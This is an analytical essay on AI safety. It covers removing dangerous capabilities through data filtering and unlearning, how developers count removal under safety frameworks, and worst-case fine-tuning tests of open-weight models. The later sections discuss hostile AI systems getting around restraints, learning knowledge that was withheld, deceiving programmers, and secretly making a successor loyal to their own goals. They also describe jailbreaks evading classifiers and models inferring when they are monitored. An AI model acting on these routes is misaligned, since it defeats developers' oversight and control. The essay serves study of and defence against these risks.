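Removal is most likely to work on specific facts that come from a fairly small set of documents and can't be deduced from other facts. Bengio and colleagues likewise report that filtering seems more effective against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours. Such specific facts are also the easiest to supply from outside, since one paper in the prompt may be enough. Removing them is therefore most valuable when they are hard to find, or when using them requires more documents than an untrained person could piece together.

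Skills are an intermediate case because a filter may remove the specialised part, such as particular laboratory techniques, but a model can probably rebuild some of the rest from related skills. Removal can also make a model worse at avoiding harm. Barez and colleagues note that a model without detailed knowledge of security flaws might fail to recognise and avoid similar flaws in new settings.

Developers can't practically remove general reasoning through unlearning or data filtering, because no particular set of documents teaches it and a model without it would be of little use. If the danger comes mostly from reasoning, as it might for some kinds of hacking or for long-term planning, they need a different safeguard.

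### The model or the model with its tools

Whether a filtered model is unable also depends on what we count as part of it. Shumailov and colleagues define a model's knowledge as any information available to it, including the prompt and anything it can retrieve. On that definition, a filtered model has knowledge of virology only while its search tool is on. This reasonably describes what the whole system can do, but it hides a difference that fine-tuning tests show is real, between a model that has to look everything up and one that already has the knowledge.

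For a safety case, the larger system matters more. The inability argument covers every realistic setting, including those where a user pastes in papers or connects a search tool. Suppose the company whose model scored 27% after removal now offers it with web search, and the score rises to 65%. The company can no longer use the 27% to argue that its product is unable to help. It could restrict what the search tool returns, but that would be a restraint, and customers could still paste in the same papers. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can connect their own search tool.

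The rise to 65% doesn't prove that the product is dangerous, though. If people with the same search tool and no model also score about 65%, the model has added nothing on those questions. The company would learn more by giving two groups of non-experts a harder, harmless task that requires combining many papers. One group would use only the search tool, and the other would also use the filtered model. If both groups do equally well, the company has some evidence that the model adds little even when it has the search tool. If the group with the model does much better, the company shouldn't call the model and search tool together incapable, even if the weights contain none of the missing facts.

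## How developers and safety frameworks count a removed capability

Many AI developers have adopted a safety framework, which sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and lists the safeguards a model needs once it reaches them. A developer that has removed a capability by data filtering or unlearning must decide how to count the removal under its framework. It can test the model after the removal and report the lower score as the model's capability, or it can assume that the model still has the capability and list the removal as a safeguard.

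This choice can determine what else the developer has to do. The company whose biosecurity score fell from 70% to 27% had decided that any score above 50% calls for extra safeguards. If it reports 27%, it doesn't need them. If it reports 70%, it has to show that the removal, together with any other safeguards, is strong enough for a model at that level. It shouldn't report 27% and then cite the removal as further evidence that the model is safe, because that counts the removal twice.

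### Which version of the model to test

Frameworks handle refusals fairly consistently. Developers try to measure what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic followed in 2025, testers had to assume that attackers might jailbreak a model or steal its weights. They therefore had to test it without safety mechanisms that could hide a capability, such as training to refuse, and consider how much a realistic attacker could gain by fine-tuning. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had reached it.

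A rule like this is harder to apply to removed capabilities. Testers have to test a filtered model as it is, so whatever it failed to learn lowers its score. After unlearning, the developer usually still has the earlier weights and could test those instead. Relearning tests suggest that the developer should do so, or at least fine-tune the unlearned model before testing it. Methods such as RMU hide knowledge much as refusal training does, so they seem to be the kind of mechanism that testers must remove under the rule.

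OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 called for two scores, one before measures to reduce risk were applied and one after. The second score determined whether OpenAI could deploy the model. A revision in April 2025 replaced the scores with separate reports on capabilities and safeguards. Under the revision, OpenAI estimates capability using a version of the model that rarely refuses for safety reasons.

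Comparing a model before and after mitigations can miss the effect of data filtering. OpenAI's report on o3-mini, a reasoning model from January 2025, listed filtering out training data that could help spread weapons as one of its mitigations. But the report's "pre-mitigation" model was presumably pretrained on the same filtered data and lacked only the later safety training. If so, its score already reflected the filtering.

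Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". If a data filter counts as a mitigation measure, Google would have to know what its model could have done with the data that was filtered out. It could only measure that directly by training a second model on unfiltered data, at roughly the cost of the first. Comparing small filtered and unfiltered models and extrapolating would be cheaper, but the experiments on token filtering and GRAM show that a filter's effect changes with model size.

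The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats filtering training data as a safeguard, as Clymer and colleagues did when they listed removal with control measures. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, from July 2025, gives filtering as an example of a safety mitigation, along with monitoring inputs and outputs and training a model to refuse. Signatories must make their mitigations robust enough against jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, taking into account how they release the model.

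The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, also treats removal as a mitigation. But its 2025 report on mitigations puts data filtering and unlearning in their own category, "capability limitation", apart from measures that shape a model's behaviour, monitor its use or restrict access to it.

These ways of counting are more consistent than they look. A filter can be a mitigation, because a developer adopts it to reduce risk, and still work by making the model less capable. A developer that has run thorough fine-tuning attacks could use the results as evidence of either mitigation or inability, since the EU's robustness requirement is close to the fine-tuning requirement of the inability argument.

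The heading matters more when a developer hasn't run such attacks. If the developer lists the removal as a safeguard, someone will presumably ask how well it holds up, but a report that gives only a low score may not prompt that question. Readers therefore need to know whether the score is low because the model is generally weak or because the developer removed the capability.

### Anthropic's filtering experiment

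In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, published by Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tested how far filtering lowers a model's score. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered text and the other on text without the documents that a classifier had marked as harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They drew the filtered text from a larger pool, so both models trained on the same number of documents.

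On WMDP questions, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. This is a drop of only 2.9 percentage points, but Chen and colleagues describe it as a reduction of 33%, because they measure each score from the 25% that a model would get by guessing:

(30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filtered model kept about two-thirds of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing, and so lost about one-third.

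To see why this is a sensible measure, suppose that a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, getting a quarter of those right. Its accuracy is then

k + (1 − k) ÷ 4

The unfiltered model's accuracy of 33.7% gives a k of about 11.6%, and the filtered model's 30.8% gives about 7.7%. So out of every thousand questions, the unfiltered model could answer about 116 without guessing, and the filtered one about 77. Real models also have partial knowledge and can rule out some options, but the calculation shows how little knowledge either model had.

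Each accuracy has a margin of 0.4 points, which matters a lot when the scores are this close to chance. If the two margins are independent, the reduction is between about 28% and 39%.

By the same measure, the fall from 70% to 27% in the company example is a reduction of about 96%, and CUT reduced Zephyr-7B's biosecurity score by about 89%. Relearning tests cast doubt on such figures for unlearning, but Anthropic's filter had a modest effect even on the initial score.

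The team built several classifiers and compared them on harmful and harmless documents written by language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with written instructions on what counts as harmful, did best with an F1 score of 0.96, where 1 would mean that it caught every harmful document and flagged no harmless ones. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, scored 0.94. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole collection, so the team used the small model for that and tried adding the larger one as a second step.

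The two-step filter slightly raised the score on the dangerous questions, while the small model on its own lowered it. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents they used to compare the classifiers. So even a developer with an excellent classifier has to train the model and test it to know whether filtering has made it less capable.

When the filter was too aggressive, the models mainly lost ability in harmless chemistry and biology. At the setting that gave the one-third reduction, their scores did not drop significantly on any test of harmless ability.

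Chen and colleagues describe the result as a reduction in harmful capabilities, which treats the removal as lower capability rather than an added safeguard. This seems fair for a model that people use as it is. But they left it to later work to measure how much of the reduction fine-tuning or prompting could reverse, so the experiment can't support an inability argument. The filter also leaves two-thirds of the measured knowledge in place, so it would be a poor basis for that argument even if the reduction couldn't be reversed.

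### Claude Opus 4 and the threshold

In May 2025, three months before Chen and colleagues published their results, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. Anthropic's policy required these safeguards for any model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it hadn't determined whether Opus 4 had reached this threshold. It had clearly ruled this out for its earlier models but could not for Opus 4, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution.

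A commenter in a later online discussion said that Anthropic had filtered some of the training data to try to keep the model below the threshold, and that the model did not end up conclusively below it. Anthropic's announcement confirms the inconclusive result, but the claim about the filter's purpose comes from the commenter.

If that account is right, Anthropic was prepared to count filtering as a reduction in capability. If the filtered model had done badly enough on the tests, the company could have released it with the lighter safeguards it used for earlier models, on the assumption that it was unable to give the help in question. Because the tests didn't settle the matter, Anthropic treated the model as capable and relied on restraints, including classifiers that block dangerous conversations and stronger protection against theft of the weights.

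This was a cautious way to handle an unclear result, and it follows from putting the burden of proof on the developer. It also shows a weakness of thresholds. A removal that takes a model from just above a threshold to just below it can exempt the developer from expensive safeguards, even if it has hardly changed the risk. But a developer that removes half of what a very knowledgeable model knows may get no credit, because the model is still above the threshold. A developer that cares mainly about complying with its framework would have little reason to filter unless it expects the model to end up near a threshold.

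### Jerry Wei's reasons and O'Brien's questions

Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, explained on X in 2026 why the company had decided that filtering was a poor fit for chemical and biological weapons. Wei acknowledged the appeal of a model that couldn't help even if someone jailbroke it or stole its weights.

But Anthropic had found that removing only very specific information, such as text directly about the weapons, had relatively small effects on what its models could do. Broader filtering had mixed results. More research might have improved them, but Jerry Wei thought that making a model truly unhelpful with the weapons would probably mean removing a very broad range of biology and chemistry, which would make it much less useful to scientists. Wei also expected filtering to become less effective as models do more of their own research with tools. Anthropic had also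 tried filtering what the tools supplied, but this didn't give enough assurance.

Anthropic preferred its Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that check conversations against written rules about what is harmful. Jerry Wei said they gave strong protection and were easy to update when attackers found new jailbreaks. Wei didn't rule out filtering training data for other threats, for example by leaving out papers about the control of AI systems.

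This sounds much more pessimistic than the post by Chen and colleagues, but the two accounts may rest on similar results. Someone could reasonably describe a fall from 33.7% to 30.8% as a relatively small effect, or as a one-third reduction in the score above the level expected from guessing. The second measure is better for judging how much knowledge a filter removed, but the knowledge that remains matters more for judging whether a model has become safe.

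Kyle O'Brien, co-lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, welcomed the account but thought people needed more evidence before changing their minds about filtering. O'Brien asked how much harmless knowledge in neighbouring subjects Anthropic's models had lost for a given reduction in dangerous ability, and whether the company had tried to restore it with further training on safe data. O'Brien also wanted to know whether Anthropic had filtered with a simple list of banned words or a pipeline with several stages, since the two could give quite different results. It wasn't clear whether the tests were textbook questions or longer practical tasks designed by experts, or whether Anthropic had run all of these experiments or partly extrapolated from simpler ones.

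O'Brien also asked what Anthropic had used to replace the documents it removed. In *Deep Ignorance*, replacing flagged documents with additional general biology text prevented most of the loss of harmless knowledge. Someone who skipped this step might overestimate how much harmless knowledge is inevitably lost through filtering.

The answers to these questions could weaken the claim that useful filtering must badly damage a model's knowledge of biology, but they bear less on Jerry Wei's point about tools. O'Brien's positive results also came from small models that had little dangerous knowledge to lose, whereas Anthropic has to make decisions about some of the most capable models in the world.

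O'Brien suggested that a company could avoid part of the trade-off by pretraining one model on filtered data and making two products from it. Well over 99% of users would get a general version with perhaps the knowledge of a first-year doctoral student. The company would train a copy further on the removed material and offer it only to registered users such as biologists. Users of the general version would rarely miss the removed knowledge, so the company could filter more broadly. GRAM is meant to produce a similar division within a single training run.

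Anthropic's decision seems to rest on two judgements. The first is that filtering, with trade-offs the company would accept, would not make its models unable to help. The second is that adding filtering as another safeguard is not worth the trade-offs when a model already has classifiers around it. A participant in the same discussion took the second judgement further, arguing that even after perfect filtering, someone has to stop the model from using dangerous material it finds online, and that a developer with a good way to do that no longer needs the filter.

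The stronger form goes too far. Classifiers sometimes fail, and a jailbreak that gets past them would get less out of a model that has to look up the removed information. The stronger form also assumes that the developer runs the model on its own servers. For open-weight models, as O'Brien pointed out, data filtering may be one of the few safeguards that remain.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

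In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. It had filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data, reusing filters from GPT-4o, but it didn't rely on this filtering to show that the release was safe. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI researchers tried to make the larger gpt-oss model as dangerous as they could before releasing it.

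They called this malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they gave the model a web browser and used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train it on tasks related to creating biological threats. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, which involve breaking into deliberately vulnerable systems. Even after this training, the model did worse in both areas than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" threshold. It may have been marginally more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it didn't substantially advance what such models could do.

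OpenAI's argument comes close to the inability argument that Clymer and colleagues describe. OpenAI tested the filtered model without its refusals and after fine-tuning it to succeed. The argument doesn't depend on why the model fell short, so it would have worked equally well for an unfiltered model with the same results. OpenAI therefore didn't have to decide whether the filter counts as lower capability or as a safeguard. The filter seems to have had little effect on the model's biology capabilities, so an argument that relied on it would have been weaker.

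The web browser made the test more realistic, since an attacker could connect one too. It also made the filter less likely to matter, because the model could look up some of what the filter had kept from it. To measure how much its filter contributed, a developer would have to repeat the attack without the browser and on an unfiltered model.

The conclusion still depends on the resources used in the test, though these were substantial. OpenAI has more expertise and computing power than almost any attacker, so its failure to reach the threshold is better evidence than an outside group's failure would be.

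The release also met two standards, a fixed capability threshold and a comparison with other open-weight models. Over time, the threshold becomes harder to stay below because people may find better ways to fine-tune the same model, while the comparison becomes easier to pass because later releases make an old model less important. A developer should say which standard its decision depends on, since a model that adds little to what attackers already have may still be quite dangerous.

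### Moonshot and Kimi K3.1 Pro

When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it relied mostly on a comparison with other models because, as The Indian Express reported, it aimed only to avoid extending the "absolute frontier" of hacking ability. The analyst Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* notes that a September report co-written by the Chinese developer Z.ai had already raised data filtering as a possible way to keep powerful hacking tools out of open models.

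Moonshot filtered only part of its model's training. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed hacking material from mid-training, a stage between pretraining and the final fine-tuning, and from its reinforcement learning tasks. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of the earlier Kimi K3, so the model presumably kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking in pretraining.

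In a government evaluation published by NIST, the US standards institute, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, though the simulation had no active defenders. The evaluators concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. A model built on K3 would almost certainly have been able to hack, whatever Moonshot left out of the later training.

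On Moonshot's internal hacking test, the new model scored 81.0%, compared with 33% for its predecessor and 90.5% for the version without the safety measures. The measures therefore removed 9.5 points of what would have been a 57.5-point increase, or about a sixth.

That may understate their effect, because the unrestricted version already scored close to the maximum of 100%. If we count failures instead, the measures doubled them, from 9.5% of the problems to 19%. Either way, most of the improvement remained. Colville reports that Moonshot attributed this to better general coding data, which also made the model better at hacking. He concludes that filtering slows such gains but doesn't stop them while general coding ability keeps improving. The test supports this for Moonshot's filter. Filtering the pretraining data as well might have had more effect, but it would probably have made the model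 considerably worse at programming.

Moonshot could still say that the model was behind the frontier. These are some of the scores in ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a Chinese news report on the release of the weights:

| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym | Moonshot's internal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 74.7 | 20.7 | 81.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 42.4 | Not reported |
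| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0 | 34.5 | Not reported |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Not reported | Not reported | 85.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4 | 15.0 | 57.1 |

But the absolute frontier is a questionable standard for an open-weight release. OpenAI and Anthropic can monitor how people use their closed models and block those who misuse them. For someone who wants to avoid that supervision, other open-weight models are the more relevant comparison. The independent tester Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K3.1 Pro the highest hacking score of any open-weight model, as Colville reports, and found that it didn't refuse any of the questions on safety grounds. By this measure, the release extended what people could do without supervision.

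Moonshot argued that open weights would also give more defenders access to such tools, instead of limiting them to a few companies. This may be a good reason to release the model, but it is an argument that the benefits outweigh the risk and doesn't make the model any less capable.

The 9.5-point gap might not last. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the licence lets people modify and fine-tune the model. ITHome puts the weights at about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when heavily compressed, which is far too much for a single home computer. That would stop most hobbyists from fine-tuning it, but not a group that can rent a large cluster of chips.

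Moonshot's two scores measure the filter's effect on the model before anyone tampered with it, not how much fine-tuning it would take to undo that effect. The company is unusually well placed to find out, because it has a version of the model without the measures. It could train the released version on the missing kinds of task and publish how much training it takes to reach 90.5%. That amount may well be fairly small, given the model's extensive knowledge of software.

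How much this matters depends on whether the model would have been behind the best closed models at hacking without the measures. If so, Moonshot's claim holds even after an attacker has completely undone the filter, and the filter adds nothing to it. If the model would have matched or passed them, the claim depends on the filter, and Moonshot needs to know how much effort it would take to reverse. In both cases, Moonshot describes hacking ability as a matter of degree and doesn't claim that the model is unable to hack. This fits the view that inability depends on conditions and on the effort needed to recover the ability, but Moonshot's claim leaves out that effort, which the view requires.

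## Whether removal escapes the case against restraints

In the cases so far, people such as customers, thieves or those who had downloaded the weights tried to bring back a removed capability. An older worry in AI safety is that a system with harmful goals of its own might work against its developer unprompted. The objection that such a system will get around any restraint may not apply to removal, if removal leaves a model unable rather than restrained.

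### Yudkowsky's case for starting with goals

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, gave an early and detailed version of this objection. For AI systems that make plans in the real world and may become far more intelligent than people, he ruled out any safety measure that relies on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because it might work well at first but would fail in the long run. The same reasoning seems to apply to an AI that lacks some knowledge but believes nothing false, since an AI that keeps learning will probably fill the gap eventually.

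Yudkowsky also thought developers should assume that nobody can constrain an AI by force. He compared them to the engineer of a toll bridge. Someone forecasting the bridge's revenue should cautiously assume half the expected traffic, but the engineer should assume ten times as much, most of it heavy trucks. Like the engineer, an AI developer should plan for a more powerful system than they expect.

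Yudkowsky criticised what he called the adversarial attitude, in which developers pile up safeguards against things an AI would do only long after it had started to go wrong. "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost," he wrote. He expected advanced AI to rewrite its own code, and argued that such a system would treat a safeguard in that code only as evidence that some programmer had once thought it a good idea. The safeguard would last only if the AI agreed with it and would restore it if someone deleted it. He thought an AI with good goals would agree, because it would want safeguards on any other new and untested AI and could see that it was new and untested too.

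He later turned this into a design rule in the article *Non-Adversarial Principle*: an AI should be designed so that it never comes into conflict with its operators. A developer who wants to keep an AI off the internet should first try to build one that wouldn't do anything there even if it had access. Disconnecting the computers is still sensible, but only as a fallback, like the containment shell built around a nuclear reactor in case the core melts down.

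The argument for the rule is that a restraint pits the developer's ingenuity against the AI's. The article treats an AI as a search through possible strategies. If the AI is looking for a way onto the internet, a developer can rely on it failing only after thinking of every route. The developer can't easily be confident of having done so, since the AI's search may be better than any human's. Even if the AI finds nothing, it has used the developer's computing power to look for ways to cause harm.

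The article admits that nobody yet knows how to follow the rule. Almost any goal gives a capable system some reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. In this view, giving a system the right goals comes first, but the fallbacks matter a good deal while developers can't do that reliably.

### Nothing to get around

The usual objection to restraints, that an ingenious model might find a way around them, applies poorly to filtering. *Non-Adversarial Principle* compares a system at odds with its own safeguards to a toaster with a tiny refrigerator inside to cool the toast. Filtering avoids this conflict because it leaves material such as virology out of the training data, so the finished model has no internal barrier to get around.

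Ignorance also doesn't depend on the system's cooperation, just as the infant in Clymer and colleagues' story of the diamond doesn't have to agree not to walk. An AI that rewrites its own code could delete a safeguard it disagreed with, but to fill a gap in its knowledge it would have to add something, which is usually harder.

This defence is much weaker for unlearning, which usually leaves the knowledge in the weights. Unlearning is then an ordinary barrier, which a system that could influence its own training could try to remove.

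Yudkowsky's objection also has less force when the danger is misuse. He objects that the developer has built its own opponent when it could have written different code, but a terrorist is an opponent whatever code the developer writes. Giving the model good goals isn't much protection either if the weights are public, since fine-tuning can undo today's safety training more easily than it can undo good filtering. The advice to start with goals may be right for a powerful system under its developer's control, but it would be poor advice on its own for someone about to publish a model's weights.

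### A contest over learning

Suppose that a system does have a harmful goal and that knowing virology would help. As in the coffee example, a system that can learn has a reason to learn whatever would help it reach its goal, just as a robber who doesn't know where the diamond is has a reason to search the house. It might read about virology, ask people, run experiments or work some of it out. Bostrom's doubts about stunting an AI by withholding information rest on a similar expectation.

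The developer can try to close these routes, for example by limiting what the system may read. But those limits are restraints, and the system might look for ways around them. The developer and the system would then be in the kind of contest that removal seemed to avoid, this time over what the system can learn.

A person can also be both unable to do something and restrained from learning it. Someone who has never been taught Finnish can't speak it. If they badly want to learn and their family hides every Finnish book, they still can't speak it, but now a restraint keeps them from learning. If an AI system wants the knowledge it lacks, its developer may have to argue both that the system is currently unable and that controls will keep it from learning what is missing.

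How much this matters depends on how many chances the system has to learn. An agent that works for weeks with web access has many more than a model with fixed weights, no tools and no memory between conversations. The agent also wouldn't need to know much about a subject to notice a gap in its knowledge. Rathi and Radford's filtered models could still recognise medical text as unfamiliar, and a model can know that virology exists without knowing any virology.

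Removal still helps in this contest. A system that already has dangerous knowledge can use it at once, but a system without it must first spend time and resources on learning, which gives people more chance to notice. Removal helps most with facts that the system can't deduce.

None of this changes the system's goals, though, and Yudkowsky's objection is partly about those. In *Omni Test* (2016), he asks developers to imagine that their AI suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome it chose. If the result would be a disaster, the AI is "only held in check by lack of knowledge and capability", which he considers a design fault even if the AI will never be anywhere near omniscient. If NASA's engineers found that a certain alignment of four planets would make a rocket explode, they would fix the program even if the planets weren't due to line up for a hundred years.

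A system with harmful goals fails this test no matter how thoroughly its developer has filtered the data. According to the article, ignorance can still serve as a second line of defence, and it is reasonable to estimate what an AI can't do and build fallbacks on that estimate, as long as the AI's safety doesn't depend on it.

This seems right as a long-term aim but too strict as a condition for using a system today. Nobody can make a model omniscient to see what it would do, and a developer who could prove that its model would pass would hardly need other evidence of safety. An inability argument is more modest and covers only realistic settings. For a developer making that argument, the test is mainly useful for identifying which premise is likely to fail first as systems get better at learning.

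### The behaviorist genie

Clymer and colleagues' example of persuasion suggests that knowing how people think could make a hostile system more dangerous than knowing virology would. Several researchers who take the threat of hostile systems seriously have therefore proposed instead that AI should know a great deal about the physical world and very little about minds.

*Behaviorist genie*, an article on Arbital, an explanatory wiki to which Yudkowsky contributed, describes one such system. Bostrom uses "genie" to mean an AI that carries out a series of limited tasks for its user. This one would be allowed to model minds, including human ones, only in certain simple, approved ways. It is named after the behaviorist psychologists, who avoided talking about what goes on inside people's heads.

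The article gives four dangers that this might reduce:

- The AI might simulate people in such detail that the simulations could themselves suffer, which it calls mindcrime.
- It might deceive or manipulate its programmers.
- It might use an understanding of its own mind to improve itself.
- It might model hostile superintelligences elsewhere in the universe and be influenced by what it expects them to do.

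An AI of this kind could still be extremely good with materials and technology, but it would have trouble working out what people value, or even what they mean by their instructions. The article calls the restriction very severe and says that most of the other problems of making a genie safe would remain.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, made two objections in a comment on the article on Arbital. He thought it would be shocking if people accepted such a large loss of usefulness for the sake of safety. He also found it hard to imagine a developer who had mostly solved the problem of controlling AI but got into trouble once the AI started thinking about people. He called that a "super scary bug" and a sign of something deeply wrong, which is close to Yudkowsky's own objection to restraints. One possible reply is that the article proposes ignorance of minds only as something that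 could make good goals easier to get right, not as a substitute for them. Christiano's first objection is harder to answer, because a fallback has to leave the AI useful enough for people to bother with it.

It is also hard to keep one subject out of a mind that understands everything around it. In *Epistemic exclusion* (2015), Yudkowsky imagines an AI that is excellent at predicting everything in the world except the contents of your basement. Because the basement affects other things, the AI would probably build something that did the job of a basement model without officially being one. He notes that practical exclusions may not need to be perfect, and that nobody had worked out how to make one last in a system that can change itself.

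Under his definition, the AI must also not want to model the excluded subject if the exclusion is to last. Data filtering doesn't meet this condition. The behaviorist genie would be uninterested in minds as well as ignorant of them, so it would have no reason to compete with its developer over learning. A filtered language model is only ignorant, and whether it would look for the missing knowledge depends on its goals, which the filter didn't change.

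### Keeping an AI ignorant of people

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) proposed more research on AI that doesn't model people at all, including their preferences and what they would approve of. Much of their concern is about how people check an AI's work. Suppose an AI designs a transit system for a new city, and the design looks good to its reviewers. If the AI knows nothing about people, the most likely reason is that the design is good. If it has an accurate model of what people approve of, it may have found a design that merely looks good to them. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this with an exam, where a high score is weaker evidence of a student's knowledge if the student practised on past papers.

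Their other main concern is bugs. If a programmer accidentally reversed a sign in the objective of an AI built around human preferences, the AI might pursue what people most want to avoid. The same error in a system that only solves puzzles would probably be much less harmful. They also think an AI that understands people could easily learn to manipulate them, because both use the same knowledge.

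They acknowledge several difficulties. An AI that doesn't know what people want is hard to instruct in complicated situations. Nearly every task also contains some information about people. A transit system is designed for human passengers, and even an abstract puzzle reveals something about whoever set it. In the conversation that Bensinger published as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (2021), Rohin Shah argued that keeping an AI ignorant of people also has a safety drawback. An AI learns about people when they check its reasoning and give it feedback, so keeping it ignorant means giving up much of that checking. Shah expected human oversight to be the more promising path.

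The proposal is close to hopeless for language models. Kumar and Garrabrant suggested that an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual world would be much less likely to develop models of people than one trained on human text and video. But language models are trained on human text, and predicting what someone will write next takes some idea of what that person knows and wants. Filtering out most virology can still leave a useful model, while filtering out every sign of how people think would leave almost nothing to train on. The entanglement argument overstates how hard it is to remove laboratory facts, but it seems about right for models of people.

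Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, considers a design that avoids human text altogether. "STEM AI" (from science, technology, engineering and mathematics) would learn only from abstract technical problems, and its developers would inspect it to check that it wasn't thinking about anything else. This is again meant to make the system much worse at tricking people. Hubinger thinks it could still be very valuable, since solving problems such as protein folding might help cure major illnesses.

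But he doesn't expect this training to produce good goals. The most capable systems of this kind would probably have goals that conflict with people's, and the hope is that withholding knowledge of people makes it easier to prevent such goals in practice. However, a system that reasons only about technical problems might build another system that isn't limited in this way. The developer would then have withheld the knowledge from the first system but not from the second.

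Hubinger also objects that STEM AI, unlike every other proposal he reviews, couldn't help researchers give later AI systems good goals, because that work involves thinking about people. It might produce powerful new technology that made advanced AI easier to build but no more likely to be safe. Ordinary filtering can create a smaller version of this problem, because the missing subject may be one that people working on defences need.

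### Text about AI in the training data

Removing text can also affect a model's inclinations. Pretraining data includes a great deal of writing about AI, such as science fiction about murderous computers and safety research on how AI might deceive people. A model told that it is an AI assistant might then behave like the AI systems in those texts. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models of 6.9 billion weights, including an unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance*.

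For one model, the team filtered out most text about AI, replacing about 9% of the main pretraining data. For two others, they left the data unfiltered and added artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

They then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them harmful but tempting for a system with goals of its own. For example, an AI designing its successor could give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The added documents covered situations like those in about two-thirds of the scenarios. The team wrote no documents for the remaining third, to see whether any effect would carry over. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action before any training as an assistant.

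| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, but adding good examples helped far more. Thousands of documents matched each question in the first column, which could partly explain the fall to 9%, but this less easily explains the fall to 6% on the other questions. After the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model with good examples still chose the harmful action less often than the unfiltered one (9% of the time versus 34%).

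These results are about what a model is inclined to do. Both actions were printed in the question, so every model could choose the harmful one, and the filtered and unfiltered models scored the same on MMLU, the general exam. Tice and colleagues say that they measured propensities, not whether a model could carry the actions out. In Clymer and colleagues' scheme, a developer would use such evidence in a trustworthiness argument, though a model that avoids the harmful action 91% of the time is not yet very trustworthy.

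The good examples often showed an AI considering a harmful action and deciding against it, so the model trained on them probably learned more about such actions, and chose them less. This fits more closely with Yudkowsky's advice to work on an AI's goals than with the proposals to keep AIs deliberately ignorant. It also resembles the earlier finding that filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to attack.

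This evidence is early, however, because the models were small and choosing between two printed options is much simpler than acting over days in the real world. Adding good examples also lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability by two to four percentage points. It did not solve the known problem that training a model on a narrow set of unsafe examples makes it behave badly in general. The inclination a model gets from pretraining can be changed later, just as gaps in its knowledge can be filled.

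Filtering out some text about AI would be an attempt to remove an ability, as it is with virology, and the contest over learning would apply to it. Tice and colleagues suggest that filtering may still be important for detailed discussions of how developers monitor their models, which could help a model work out when someone is watching. Jerry Wei of Anthropic similarly mentioned leaving out papers on the control of AI systems. A model that assists with AI research would come across much of the same information in its work, so a developer would have to control what the model reads on the job as well as in training.
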